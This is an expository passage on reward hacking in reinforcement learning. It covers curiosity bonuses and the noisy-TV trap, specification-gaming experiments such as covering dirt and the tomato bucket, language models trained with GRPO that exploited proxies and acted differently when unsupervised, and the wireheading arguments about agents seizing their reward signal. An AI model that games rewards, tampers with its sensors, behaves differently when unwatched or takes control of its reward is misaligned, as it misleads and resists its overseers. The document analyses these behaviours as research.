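where e_t is the reward for the task and i_t is the bonus. In a small world the bonus can depend on a count, for example 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited its present state. Counting is little use with a camera, because the agent hardly ever receives exactly the same image twice.

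Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used prediction error instead. A network f takes the current image xₜ and the agent's action aₜ and predicts what the agent will see next. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction,

i_t = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²,

where φ converts an image into a shorter list of numbers, or simply keeps the pixels. The network trains on whatever the agent sees, so its errors tend to shrink in familiar places and the agent does better to move on. Researchers call such an agent curious.

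In a simulated maze of nine rooms, the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 only for reaching it. It never found the goal without the bonus, but usually learned to reach it every time when the bonus was added. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on 48 Atari video games with the bonus alone and no access to the score. These agents outscored random play in 70 or 75 percent of the games, depending on the choice of φ.

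### Why static keeps its value

Suppose a pixel is 0 when black and 1 when white, and an untrained network guesses 0.5 for every pixel. When the agent first looks down a corridor, the squared error is 0.25 per pixel. If each look moves the guess halfway to the correct value, each look cuts the squared error to a quarter of what it was.

Now put the agent in front of a screen on which every pixel turns black or white at random. If the network guesses q, the expected squared error is

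½q² + ½(1 − q)² = ¼ + (q − ½)².

The best guess is ½, and the error is then 0.25 for as long as the agent watches.

| Bonus per pixel | Corridor | Random screen |
|---|---|---|
| First look | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second look | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| Third look | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| Total after 100 looks | 0.33 | 25 |

On the first look, the agent cannot tell a new corridor from the screen. After that, even a new corridor offers no more reward than the screen does, and the agent has to travel to reach it.

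If a pixel is white with probability p, the expected error has two parts:

expected error = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty. It exists because the network hasn't yet learned p, and it shrinks with more data. The second part is irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty, which remains however much data the network receives. A reward for exploration should measure only the first part, but prediction error is the sum of both.

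Whether prediction error is irreducible depends partly on the agent. A computer might generate the static by a fixed rule that a better network could learn. Burda and colleagues point out that a weak learning algorithm, an overly simple network or a restricted view can trap an agent just as true randomness does.

### From Schmidhuber to the noisy television

Soon after proposing rewards for prediction error, Schmidhuber (1991) warned in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that in a partly random environment, an agent rewarded this way would concentrate on the parts that nobody can predict, although its model could not improve there. He proposed rewarding the model's improvement instead of its error, and tested this in a world of 100 states that responded to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the fixed rules fell up to ten times faster than under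 random search. This supports his proposal, but the test did not include an agent rewarded for raw error, so it didn't show how much the random parts would hold back such an agent.

Burda and colleagues tested the trap 27 years later by adding a television to their nine-room maze, with an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but the agents sometimes came to reach the goal consistently if training ran long enough, so the television was less than the "irresistible attraction" of the thought experiment. The goal reward may have helped, since an agent that stumbled on the goal would be rewarded for returning.

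The researchers had built the television because they saw no such trap in their games. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes one they then found by accident in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a player crosses rooms full of hazards and may need hundreds of steps to get from one reward to the next. They had made the controls "sticky", so the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would carry it across, and the two possible next images were completely different.

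This agent averaged 400 points, while an agent with no exploration bonus averaged 2,497, so the bonus lowered the score in this game. If we take the agent without a bonus as the base policy and the game score as the true objective, the result meets one of Laidlaw's two conditions for reward hacking, because the agent scored lower than the base policy. It also meets the other condition if larger bonuses go with higher scores in ordinary play, as they seem to in many games.

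Burda and colleagues' own method, random network distillation (RND), scored 8,152, against 4,753 for an average human player. In RND, one network has random weights that never change, and a second network learns to reproduce its output for the current image. The bonus is the second network's error. The agent no longer has to predict what comes next, and the correct output for a given image is always the same, so uncertainty about which room comes next earns no bonus once both rooms are familiar. But a television that keeps showing new images can still earn the agent a bonus, because the second network can make errors on images it hasn't seen.

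### Noise the agent can switch on

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes passive noise, which is already present, such as a television someone left on, from noise that an action triggers. Passive noise that reaches every part of the world equally, like uniform sensor error, doesn't change which policy is best. Passive noise in one place attracts an agent only if it goes there and looks. An agent can trigger noise wherever it is with a single action.

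Triggered noise also defeats a common filter. Designers can obtain φ by training a network to infer the agent's action from two successive images. The resulting features tend to encode what the agent affects and omit the rest, so they may omit static on a distant wall but are much less likely to omit a screen that changes when the agent presses a button.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, found a natural example, with no added television, in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives through mazes robbing banks, and the banks move to new random positions whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. A curious agent with this filter kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict.

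The same paper argues that sticky controls cannot trap an agent in this way, because their randomness doesn't depend on what the agent does. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge is a counterexample. It had no influence over when the controls would stick, but it could choose to stand where sticking made the largest difference to the next image. An ore rover could likewise find wind-blown dust unremarkable on open ground and endlessly rewarding at the edge of a cliff, where a gust decides whether its camera sees rock or sky. (Agents that alter their own observations to raise a task score are the subject of the next section.)

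### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' remedy is to predict the noise as well as the image. One network produces two outputs for each pixel, an average μ and a variance σ². The bonus is

i_t = Σ (x − μ)² − η Σ σ²,

where the sums run over the pixels of the next image and η sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. On the random screen the network learns a variance of 0.25 per pixel, so with η = 1 the bonus averages zero.

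The network could make every error look like noise by always predicting a large variance. Its training therefore minimises

Σ (x − μ)²/σ² + λ Σ ln σ².

A larger variance reduces the first term and raises the second, and λ sets the charge for claiming noise.

The main test used small grid worlds of four or six rooms. One otherwise useless action replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error explored far fewer states, while the new method was almost unaffected. RND also did badly. An ensemble method, which trains several networks and rewards disagreement between them, avoided this problem. But both it and RND failed in Super Mario and Space Invaders when the extra action replaced the game image with random photographs. The new method kept exploring in both games.

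Its success depends heavily on λ. In the grid world with noise, agents reached 92 new states with λ at 0.1 but only 5 with λ at 1. Without noise, they reached 100 and 85, so a designer who tuned λ there would have little warning of the drop. The estimates of variance are also unreliable on unfamiliar images, which are the ones an explorer most needs to judge. If the network overestimated the noise in a new valley, the rover would get no reward for going there.

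### Rewarding progress

Hou and colleagues return to Schmidhuber's idea in learning progress monitoring (LPM), which rewards an agent for the drop in its model's error since the last update. In the earlier example, the agent would earn 0.25 − 0.063 ≈ 0.19 per pixel for its second look down the corridor and about 0.06 for all later looks together. It would earn nothing on average from the random screen once the network had settled on ½. Schmidhuber (2010) illustrates the result with an agent surrounded by red boxes that reward its curiosity and blue boxes full of white noise. The agent only needs to learn to open the next unopened red box.

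LPM compares logarithms of the error, so halving a small error earns as much as halving a large one. It also uses a second network, g, to estimate what the previous model's error would have been:

i_t = g(oₜ, aₜ) − ln(error of the current model),

where oₜ is the observation. The estimate matters because a single noisy comparison can come out negative even when the model has learned something.

In a first test, the networks had to predict one handwritten digit from another. A 0 led to the same 0, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. LPM's rewards for both kinds of transition reached zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker's method took about 400, and until then it gave higher rewards for the random digits, so an agent would have favoured them.

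The agents then explored a three-room maze with 2,176 possible states. LPM visited 1,434 of them when one wall showed static and 1,340 when an idle action triggered random photographs, more than any other method in both cases. Without noise, a method that rewards images unlike those in the agent's memory did slightly better than LPM, visiting 1,276 states.

In another test, Hou and colleagues measured how much of the range of positions and speeds a simulated car covered as it moved around a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned a random observation.

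| Source of the bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in features the agent affects | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced LPM's coverage the least, but four of its six rivals covered more ground without noise. With noise, its lead over the ensemble is smaller than the variation between LPM's five runs.

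Rewarding learning progress has a drawback too, because a subject that takes a long time to show any improvement looks the same as noise at first, and the agent may leave before the improvement starts. The proof that LPM's reward tracks the information gained assumes that noise is independent and normally distributed, and random photographs don't meet that assumption.

### Crediting each discovery once

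*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) starts from ensemble disagreement. Five networks trained on the random screen for long enough will all predict ½, so they agree even though they are all wrong about each frame. Their predictions will probably differ in an unexplored room, because each network extrapolates differently to what it hasn't been trained on.

Their agent plans by imagining paths about 15 steps long and scoring each step. If it adds up the disagreement along a path, it can earn full credit again and again for the same uncertain junction. Conditional information gain, or CIG, subtracts what earlier steps on the path would already have revealed:

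i_t = ln(Kₜ + c − Eₜ).

Here Kₜ is the networks' disagreement at step t, c is an allowance for noise, and Eₜ is the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps explain. Suppose the disagreement is 1 at each of two steps, and c is 0.1. If the two disagreements are about unrelated things, E₂ is 0 and the quantity inside the logarithm at the second step is 1.1. If they are about exactly the same thing, E₂ is 1²/1.1 ≈ 0.91 and the quantity falls to 0.19.

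Joseph and colleagues ran 12 tasks, five of which contained noise that the agent could trigger. In the three noisy grid worlds, only CIG and Plan2Explore, which uses the same ensemble without the subtraction, still solved the task with any regularity, and CIG solved it more often. In one noise-free grid world, CIG had about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore, so most of the benefit there came from avoiding repetition rather than noise. On a maze with obstructed doors, a method that seeks varied states had twice as many successes as CIG, but only when there was no noise.

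The paper describes both ensemble methods as immune to noise "by construction", which is too strong. The networks' disagreement vanishes only after they have all learned the right average, and varied images can delay that for a long time. Plan2Explore did worse in a maze for a simulated four-legged robot when the researchers added noise, and ensembles had already failed on Mavor-Parker's photographs. CIG held up better, but it used five networks and short imagined paths, and nobody has shown that it would hold up over a search lasting hundreds of steps.

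### The dark room

An agent rewarded for minimising surprise has the opposite problem, because it has reason to stay where nothing happens. In a dark, silent room its prediction error soon reaches zero, while its first look down a new corridor would reduce its reward by 0.25 per pixel.

Cognitive scientists take this case seriously because of predictive processing, the theory that the mind's basic aim is to minimise errors in predicting its experience. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) asks why, on this theory, anyone would leave a dark room. Hunger alone is not an answer, because a person lying in the dark can accurately predict growing hunger. The theory has to explain why prediction error would make them get up and eat.

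Defenders reply that surprise is relative to the agent's expectations. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes unpredictable input from input that is improbable under the agent's model, which may include an innate expectation of not being dehydrated. Staying in a dark room would violate that expectation. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, add that these expectations must be optimistic. An animal keeps expecting normal blood sugar during a famine and reduces the resulting error by finding food.

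Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer by describing a room with a nutrient drip and a thermostat. The room satisfies every bodily expectation, yet people would still want to leave. If defenders add expectations of friends and mountain walks, they are just calling the person's desires expectations. Predictions also don't generally fulfil themselves. For example, someone who expects to drink too much at a party may ask friends to prevent it.

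In another reply, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent minimising surprise over the long run should explore now so that it can predict better later. In their formulation, the quantity the agent minimises includes a term that rewards expected information. Sun and Firestone object that the theory doesn't specify how far ahead the agent looks, and that people reread favourite poems from which they learn little.

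Klein adds that a theory can fit behaviour without describing what produces it. That matters less to an engineer, who only needs the machine to leave the room. But both replies lead to designs the engineer already knows. A built-in expectation of finding ore has to refer to something the rover can measure, so it is another proxy for ore, and a term that rewards information is a curiosity bonus.

### Would a perfect information reward be enough?

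*Novelty or Surprise?* distinguishes surprisal, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability, from Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Every frame of static has high surprisal, but once the agent knows that the screen is random, another frame changes none of its beliefs. If designers could calculate Bayesian surprise exactly and use it as the information reward, the agent would get zero reward for watching more static, and the noise would no longer attract it.

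The agent would still have no particular reason to look for ore. Suppose one rock in a hundred contains it. Testing a rock then settles a question whose answer is nearly always no, and the expected information is

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

If one rock in a hundred is ore, checking whether a rock is ore yields about 0.08 bits of information on average. If worthless pebbles come in four equally common colours, looking at one yields 2 bits, about 25 times as much. A rover rewarded only for information would therefore catalogue pebbles instead of looking for ore. Designers add exploration bonuses because targets are rare, but that rarity also makes checking for ore uninformative on average.

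Designers could reward the rover only for information about ore. This would require a model of how ore relates to the sensor's readings, and the weaknesses of that link would carry over to the reward. It would also send the rover to the rocks it is least sure about, since examining a rock already known to contain ore would provide no new information.

In experiments with imperfect bonuses, agents have already learned a great deal that doesn't help with the task. Burda and colleagues' curious agents scored below random play in a few Atari games. After their RND agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it repeatedly jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience. In Bank Heist, one version of Mavor-Parker's agent escaped the random banks and learned that the police don't chase a driver who robs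 nobody. It could then explore the maze without being chased, but it wasn't pursuing the game's objective, which is to rob banks.

An information reward has the advantage over prediction error that it eventually runs out, leaving only the task reward, because a finite world contains a finite amount to learn. How long this takes depends on how much there is to learn besides the target. On open ground, it could take longer than the rover's operating life.

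Curiosity does better than this in many games, and Burda and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Game designers arrange new sights and challenges to lead players through the task, so an agent that looks for novelty tends to make progress. Nobody has arranged an ore field to guide a search, and its most informative ground may contain no ore.

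## Changing what the sensor sees: experiments with a hidden true score

The searching agents described so far have mostly raised their scores by choosing where to look. An agent that can move things can also change what its sensor sees. To measure how much this harms the designers' true objective, experimenters build small worlds in which they can record a hidden score for that objective at every step.

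### A vacuum cleaner that collects the same dirt twice

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) consider a cleaning machine whose owner judges it by how much dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift. They warn that a clever machine would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition, the machine dumps the dirt it has collected back on the floor and cleans it up again.

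Let dₜ be the grams of dirt on the floor after step t. A reward for collecting dirt pays for every fall in d and ignores every rise:

Σ max(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ, 0).

If the floor starts with 10 grams, a machine that collects them and stops earns 10. A machine that goes on to dump and re-collect them five times earns 60 and leaves the floor no cleaner. The owner could remove this incentive by charging for dumping at the same rate. The reward is then

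Σ (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) = d₀ − d_T,

where T is the last step. Everything in between cancels, so the machine earns 10 however often it repeats the cycle.

The later edition instead recommends a reward of one point for each clean square at each time step. Dumping dirt then loses points for as long as the dirt stays on the floor. The general advice is to reward the state of the world one wants rather than the behaviour one expects to produce it.

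Both repairs require measuring how clean the floor is, which Russell and Norvig note is harder than weighing the dirt. If the sensor can't detect dirt under a rug, the machine gains nothing by dumping dirt but can gain by hiding it there.

### Covering dirt in CleaningGridWorld

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulated world around this possibility. CleaningGridWorld is a 5-by-5 grid with four dirt cells and one disposal bin. At each of 40 steps, the agent can move to a neighbouring cell, use its vacuum or lay a rug over dirt in its own cell. The vacuum holds one unit of dirt, so the agent has to empty it at the bin before picking up another.

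The proxy is the number of cells that are empty or covered, which is what a cheap dirt sensor would report. It starts at 20, because the bin and the four dirt cells don't count, and can reach 24. The true reward is 1 for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin, up to 4. Covering or vacuuming a dirt cell immediately raises the proxy by 1. Carrying the dirt to the bin doesn't raise the proxy further, but it is the only way to raise the true reward.

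Osei first wrote two policies by hand, one that covered all the dirt and one that took dirt to the bin, and ran them on 20 random layouts. Their proxy scores were almost the same. Osei then trained a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network making the estimates, on a single fixed layout. The agent's reward at each step was the change in the proxy, plus a small bonus for moving towards dirt or, when carrying some, towards the bin. The bonus has a mathematical form that leaves the best policy unchanged, so it should speed up learning without adding a new loophole.

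A second agent also paid a penalty of 2 for each covering and for ending the run with undelivered dirt on board.

| Policy | Final proxy (at most 24) | True reward (at most 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, covers dirt | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Hand-written, uses the bin | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | 23 | 0 |
| Trained with the penalty | 23 | 2 |

The agent trained on the proxy alone covered two dirt cells and delivered nothing, while the agent trained with the penalty covered none and delivered two units. Covered and empty cells have different codes in the first agent's input, so its network could distinguish them, but its reward counted them as the same.

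The hand-written policies show that the proxy is hackable in Skalse's sense, since covering everything scores slightly higher on the proxy and far lower on the true reward. The small difference in proxy score matters mainly because covering is easier to learn. It takes one action, while a delivery requires the agent to pick up the dirt, cross the grid and empty the vacuum before it can collect more.

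### Proxy gain equals true reward plus cost

Osei assigns a penalty of 1 to each covering and to each unit still on board at the end. Following a single unit of dirt shows that, with these penalties, an exact relationship holds in every run.

| What happens to the unit | Proxy gain | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent picks it up and keeps it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
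| The agent leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each row the first number equals the sum of the other two. Adding up all four units gives

proxy gain = true reward + cost.

If something in the system prevents the cost from exceeding a cap K, it follows that

true reward ≥ proxy gain − K.

With a cap of 1, for example, an agent that raises the proxy by 3 must have delivered at least 2 units. This bound holds in every run, whereas a penalty only discourages gaming on average. The bound doesn't guarantee any cleaning, because an agent that stands still has a proxy gain of 0 and satisfies it. Osei hasn't trained an agent under a hard cap. The system could easily block the rug action, but to rule out undelivered dirt it would have to forbid pick-ups when too little time remains to reach the bin.

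The identity also exposes problems in the reported results. The agent trained with the penalty had a proxy gain of 3, a true reward of 2 and a cost of 1. It covered nothing, so it must have ended the run with a unit on board, but Osei describes the policy as free of abandonment. For the agent trained on the proxy alone, Osei lists a gain of 2, but a rise from 20 to 23 is a gain of 3. An unreported third unit that the agent picked up and kept would explain the difference.

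Discounting may explain why the penalty didn't prevent the undelivered unit. The learning algorithm multiplies a reward k steps away by 0.95ᵏ. Picking up dirt earns 1 immediately, but the penalty of 2 comes only at the end, so at pick-up it counts as 2 × 0.95ᵏ, which is less than 1 if at least 14 steps remain. The network's input also doesn't include the time, so the network can't directly tell when the penalty is near.

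### How much did the penalty do?

The two trained agents differed in more than the penalty. The agent with the penalty trained for 800 episodes and the other for 500. Osei also recorded 20 demonstration runs of a policy that delivers dirt, and half of each training batch for the penalised agent came from these recordings. The other agent apparently had no demonstrations.

The demonstrations clearly mattered. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote them in the agent's memory, and its true reward fell back towards that of the agent trained on the proxy alone, even though the rest of the method was meant to discourage gaming. Isolating the penalty's effect would require a third agent, trained for 800 episodes with the same demonstrations but no penalty. Osei doesn't report one, and the published comparison gives one final run for each of the other two agents, on one layout.

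A more basic limitation is that the penalty names exploits that the designer already knew about. Osei stresses that the agent never receives the true reward in training. But the identity lets anyone who knows the proxy gain and the cost find the true reward by subtraction. Leaving aside discounting and the movement bonus, the penalised agent's total reward is

proxy gain − 2 × cost = true reward − cost.

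With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, this would equal the true reward. A designer who can detect every covering and every undelivered unit therefore doesn't need a proxy. The ore company does need one unless it assays its rocks.

The identity also depends on each unit of dirt having exactly one outcome. Osei notes that it may fail if the agent can handle several units at once, or if one action can both help and harm the true objective.

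### The bucket and the tomatoes

Covering dirt changes the scene in front of the sensor, but in one of the grids Leike and colleagues published in 2017, the agent can change its own view instead. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at each step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. When the agent steps into a cell that holds a bucket, the bucket goes over its head and every plant looks watered.

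The hidden score counts the plants that are actually watered. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, note that every grid has such a score. In some grids it differs from the reward, which means the reward is misspecified. The other grids use the same function for both and test whether the agent can cope with another difficulty, such as the shifted lava crossing.

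The drying rate shows why the bucket is attractive. Suppose a full round of the plants takes 12 steps. An agent that keeps walking finds each plant still watered, on average, for

(1 − 0.97¹²) / (12 × 0.03) ≈ 85%

of the time. In the bucket, the figure appears to be 100 percent. Moving into the bucket therefore raises the reward by less than a fifth, but after 50 steps there only about 22 percent of the plants that were watered at the start are still watered.

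Leike and colleagues trained their two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, 20 times each and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both learned to use the bucket, with high rewards and poor hidden scores. This is tampering, and it followed from ordinary training on the reward. (The next section takes up the argument that capable agents will do this in general.)

One objection is that the test is unfair. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler. The agent could find out by stepping back out, because the plants would look dry again, whereas a sprinkler would have left them wet. But it has no incentive to check, since it already gets the highest available reward in the bucket. An agent that fails at the lava crossing does have a reason to improve, because it loses reward. Leike and colleagues chose cases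 like the bucket deliberately, because they want agents that follow the spirit of an objective even when its wording is faulty.

### The same grids with language models

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models from 2025 on the grids. Each model received the grid as text, along with its four most recent observations and actions, and chose one move at a time for up to 50 steps. The tomato results, averaged over 100 runs, were as follows.

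| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders, so choosing a gardener by observed reward would mean picking the worst of the four, although the hidden scores of the first three are close. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's observed reward equaled its hidden score in all five batches of runs, which suggests that it stayed out of the bucket. It still watered few plants. Çağatan and Zhao estimate the best possible hidden score at about 15, but that estimate comes from the 2017 paper, where runs lasted up to 100 steps, so it may be too high for runs of 50.

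GPT-5-mini's gap shows that it spent much of its time in the bucket, but not why. The prompt specified which symbol represented the model and which moves it could make, but didn't mention tomatoes, a goal or a reward. The history also left out the rewards it had earned. Without any information about a reward, GPT-5-mini couldn't have been trying to raise the observed one. It may have walked to the bucket because it was the most distinctive cell on the grid.

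Another grid gives some support to this reading. In it, an agent on its way to a goal passes a cell that may switch it off, and the designers want it to accept that risk instead of disabling the switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score of 41.27, but its written reasoning shows that it mistook the cell, marked "I", for an item to collect. When the cell switched it off, it concluded that it had picked the item up. A misunderstanding can therefore lead to a good hidden score, and presumably to a bad one too.

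### Telling a model the goal

Çağatan and Zhao withheld the goal partly to stop models from recognising a published test and imitating safe behaviour. They also used Boat Race, a small version of the CoastRunners problem, to test whether withholding the goal explained the failures. The agent is supposed to go clockwise around a track. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the correct direction and loses 1 at every step. The hidden score is its clockwise movement minus its anticlockwise movement.

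An agent that steps on and off one arrow tile gets the same reward as one that does laps. It enters the tile every second step, so its reward over 50 steps is 25 × 3 − 50 = 25. Its hidden score stays near zero because the movements cancel, while doing laps gives a hidden score of nearly 50.

| Model and prompt | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, no goal | −19.94 | −9.06 |
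| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no goal | 24.07 | 48.42 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out the intended route from the grid alone. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the prompt isn't the main cause of the gap between the two models, because Qwen3-235B-Instruct still trailed after they told it the goal. But that one added instruction closed more than half of the gap, 31 of 57 points.

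The rest of the difference looks like incompetence. Qwen3-235B-Instruct originally earned −19.94, whereas exploiting the arrow tile would have earned it about 25, though Çağatan and Zhao call its behaviour a clear exploit. Even with the goal in its prompt, the model did poorly on both scores. GPT-5-mini is a better candidate for gaming. In one run it noted in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth over an arrow tile, then carried on. But its average reward was only 9.43, and Çağatan and Zhao didn't report a run where they told it the goal.

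The test also leaves the tomato result open. It used a different grid, and the only model tested was the one that had stayed out of the bucket. A direct test would tell GPT-5-mini to keep the plants watered and see whether it still went to the bucket. (A later section reports how often current models cheat on tasks whose goals they know.)

### Training language models on the observed reward

The objection about prompts is weaker against Çağatan and Zhao's second experiment, which used the observed reward to train the models. They trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion adjustable weights, on four of the grids, excluding the tomato grid. The training algorithm, GRPO, runs several attempts from the same start and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

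In Boat Race, models of every size learned to step on and off one arrow tile. At the two larger sizes, the observed reward settled at about 22, close to the maximum of 25, while the hidden score ended near zero. Both scores were between −23 and −36 for all four models before training, so training on the reward produced the exploit.

The second grid tests whether an agent behaves differently when unsupervised. A short route to a goal crosses a tile that lowers the observed reward by 30 if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the runs. The hidden score drops by 30 whether or not the supervisor is there. The two smallest models raised their observed reward sharply while their hidden scores stayed near zero. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40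 and 25 before Çağatan and Zhao ran out of computing budget.

The larger models' scores suggest which routes they learned to take. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 40 after the step penalties, and ignore the few extra steps of the long route. Always crossing the tile then gives an average observed reward of 40 − 15 = 25 and a hidden score of 10, as with the 7-billion-parameter model. Crossing only when the supervisor is absent gives 40 and 25, as with the 14-billion-parameter model. Because the goal is worth at most 50, a model that crossed in every run could average no more than 35. The largest model must therefore usually have taken the long route under supervision, although Çağatan and Zhao write that the models never discover the safe route. Its hidden score suggests that it took the short route when the supervisor was absent.

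The paper also states that training fails to improve the hidden scores, but its own figures contradict this. The 14-billion-parameter model's hidden score rose from −62.5 to about 25 on the supervisor grid and from about −29 to zero in Boat Race. With the untrained model as the base policy, neither result is reward hacking under Laidlaw's definition. The models got better at moving around the grid, which helped both scores, but then stopped short of what the designers wanted.

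Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, since a model that finds a rewarding habit early never tries the alternatives. They tried crediting individual steps, encouraging exploration in the prompt, providing a history of ten steps instead of two, and adding a bonus for varied output. None of these worked, and a larger bonus for variety made the output incoherent. Better exploration could help where the reward is right, as in a third grid, where most models learned to end the run quickly in the water instead of finding the goal. In Boat Race it would make little difference, because a full lap earns no more than stepping on and off the same tile.

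## The argument that a capable agent will take control of its sensor

The agents that learned to stand in a bucket came across it by chance in a small grid, and training then reinforced the habit. Several theorists have gone further and argued that an agent that understands its situation well enough will realize it can control its own reward, and will do so deliberately. Researchers often call this kind of tampering "wireheading".

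### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and an agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can replace the real observation with any observation the agent specifies.

They then asked what four ideal agents with unlimited computing power would do once the agents had good evidence that such a box existed. An agent that maximises reward would program the box to report the maximum reward at every step. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes would have the box display the observations that count as success. An agent that maximises correct predictions would choose something easy to predict, much like sitting in a dark room. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would mostly leave the box alone, because it learns nothing about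 the world from observations it wrote itself.

For the reward maximiser, let P be the probability that the box exists and r̄ the average reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent expects without using it. Using the box earns at least P per step. Ignoring it earns at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

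P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

With r̄ at 0.6, the threshold is about 71 percent.

The conclusion follows almost by definition, because the agent maximises a number and the box sets that number. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a tile that replaces every later reward with about 10¹⁶, which is more than the agent could ever earn by doing the intended task in that grid.

Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's code. Once the box guarantees the maximum reward, the agent can lose reward only if its code is changed. They argue that under simplified conditions this agent would behave exactly like one that aims only to survive, so an agent that has deluded itself about its reward may still act vigorously in the world.

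### The ore or the detector?

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already learned about the box. In a 2022 paper, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne examined how it would learn this. Cohen explains their reasoning in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

Cohen imagines a magic box that truthfully displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen so far is consistent with the reward being either the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. Holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera would distinguish the two explanations. The ore rover faces the same ambiguity. Its reward could depend on the ore in the rock or on the X-rays that reach the detector,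 and if the instrument has always worked, the rover can't tell which from past data.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for useful information.
3. It doesn't start out treating the signal explanation as vastly less likely than the world explanation.
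4. Testing the two explanations is cheap.
5. Some course of action available to the agent would give it lasting control of the signal.
6. An agent much more capable than the people opposing it would win a contest for that control.

If the first four assumptions hold, the agent runs a test, and the result favours the signal. If the other two also hold, the agent secures the signal against all interference, including ours. The University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, describes the outcome as a competition for energy that leaves people none for growing food.

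### How well the assumptions hold

A theorem gives the first assumption some support. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that performs nearly as well as possible across a large set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. A rover that copes with dirty windows, worn detectors and new kinds of rock would probably need to represent how its readings arise. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent would use this knowledge to pursue the signal. Cohen also accepts that an agent can do a narrow job well without reasoning about where its reward comes from.

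He calls the second assumption likely but not inevitable, and has designed an agent that violates it.

Whether the third assumption holds depends on the job. Cohen expects it to fail for a chess program, because "I am rewarded for winning" is far simpler than an explanation involving a planet and a computer that evaluates the game, and the program has no obvious way to test the difference by moving pawns. The assumption is more plausible for the ore rover, which needs a detailed model of its spectrometer anyway. One of the interviewers suggests covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those readings don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could keep the signal explanation by amending it slightly, so that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. He thinks repeated amendments might make that explanation too complicated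 for the agent to take seriously, and would like researchers to investigate this.

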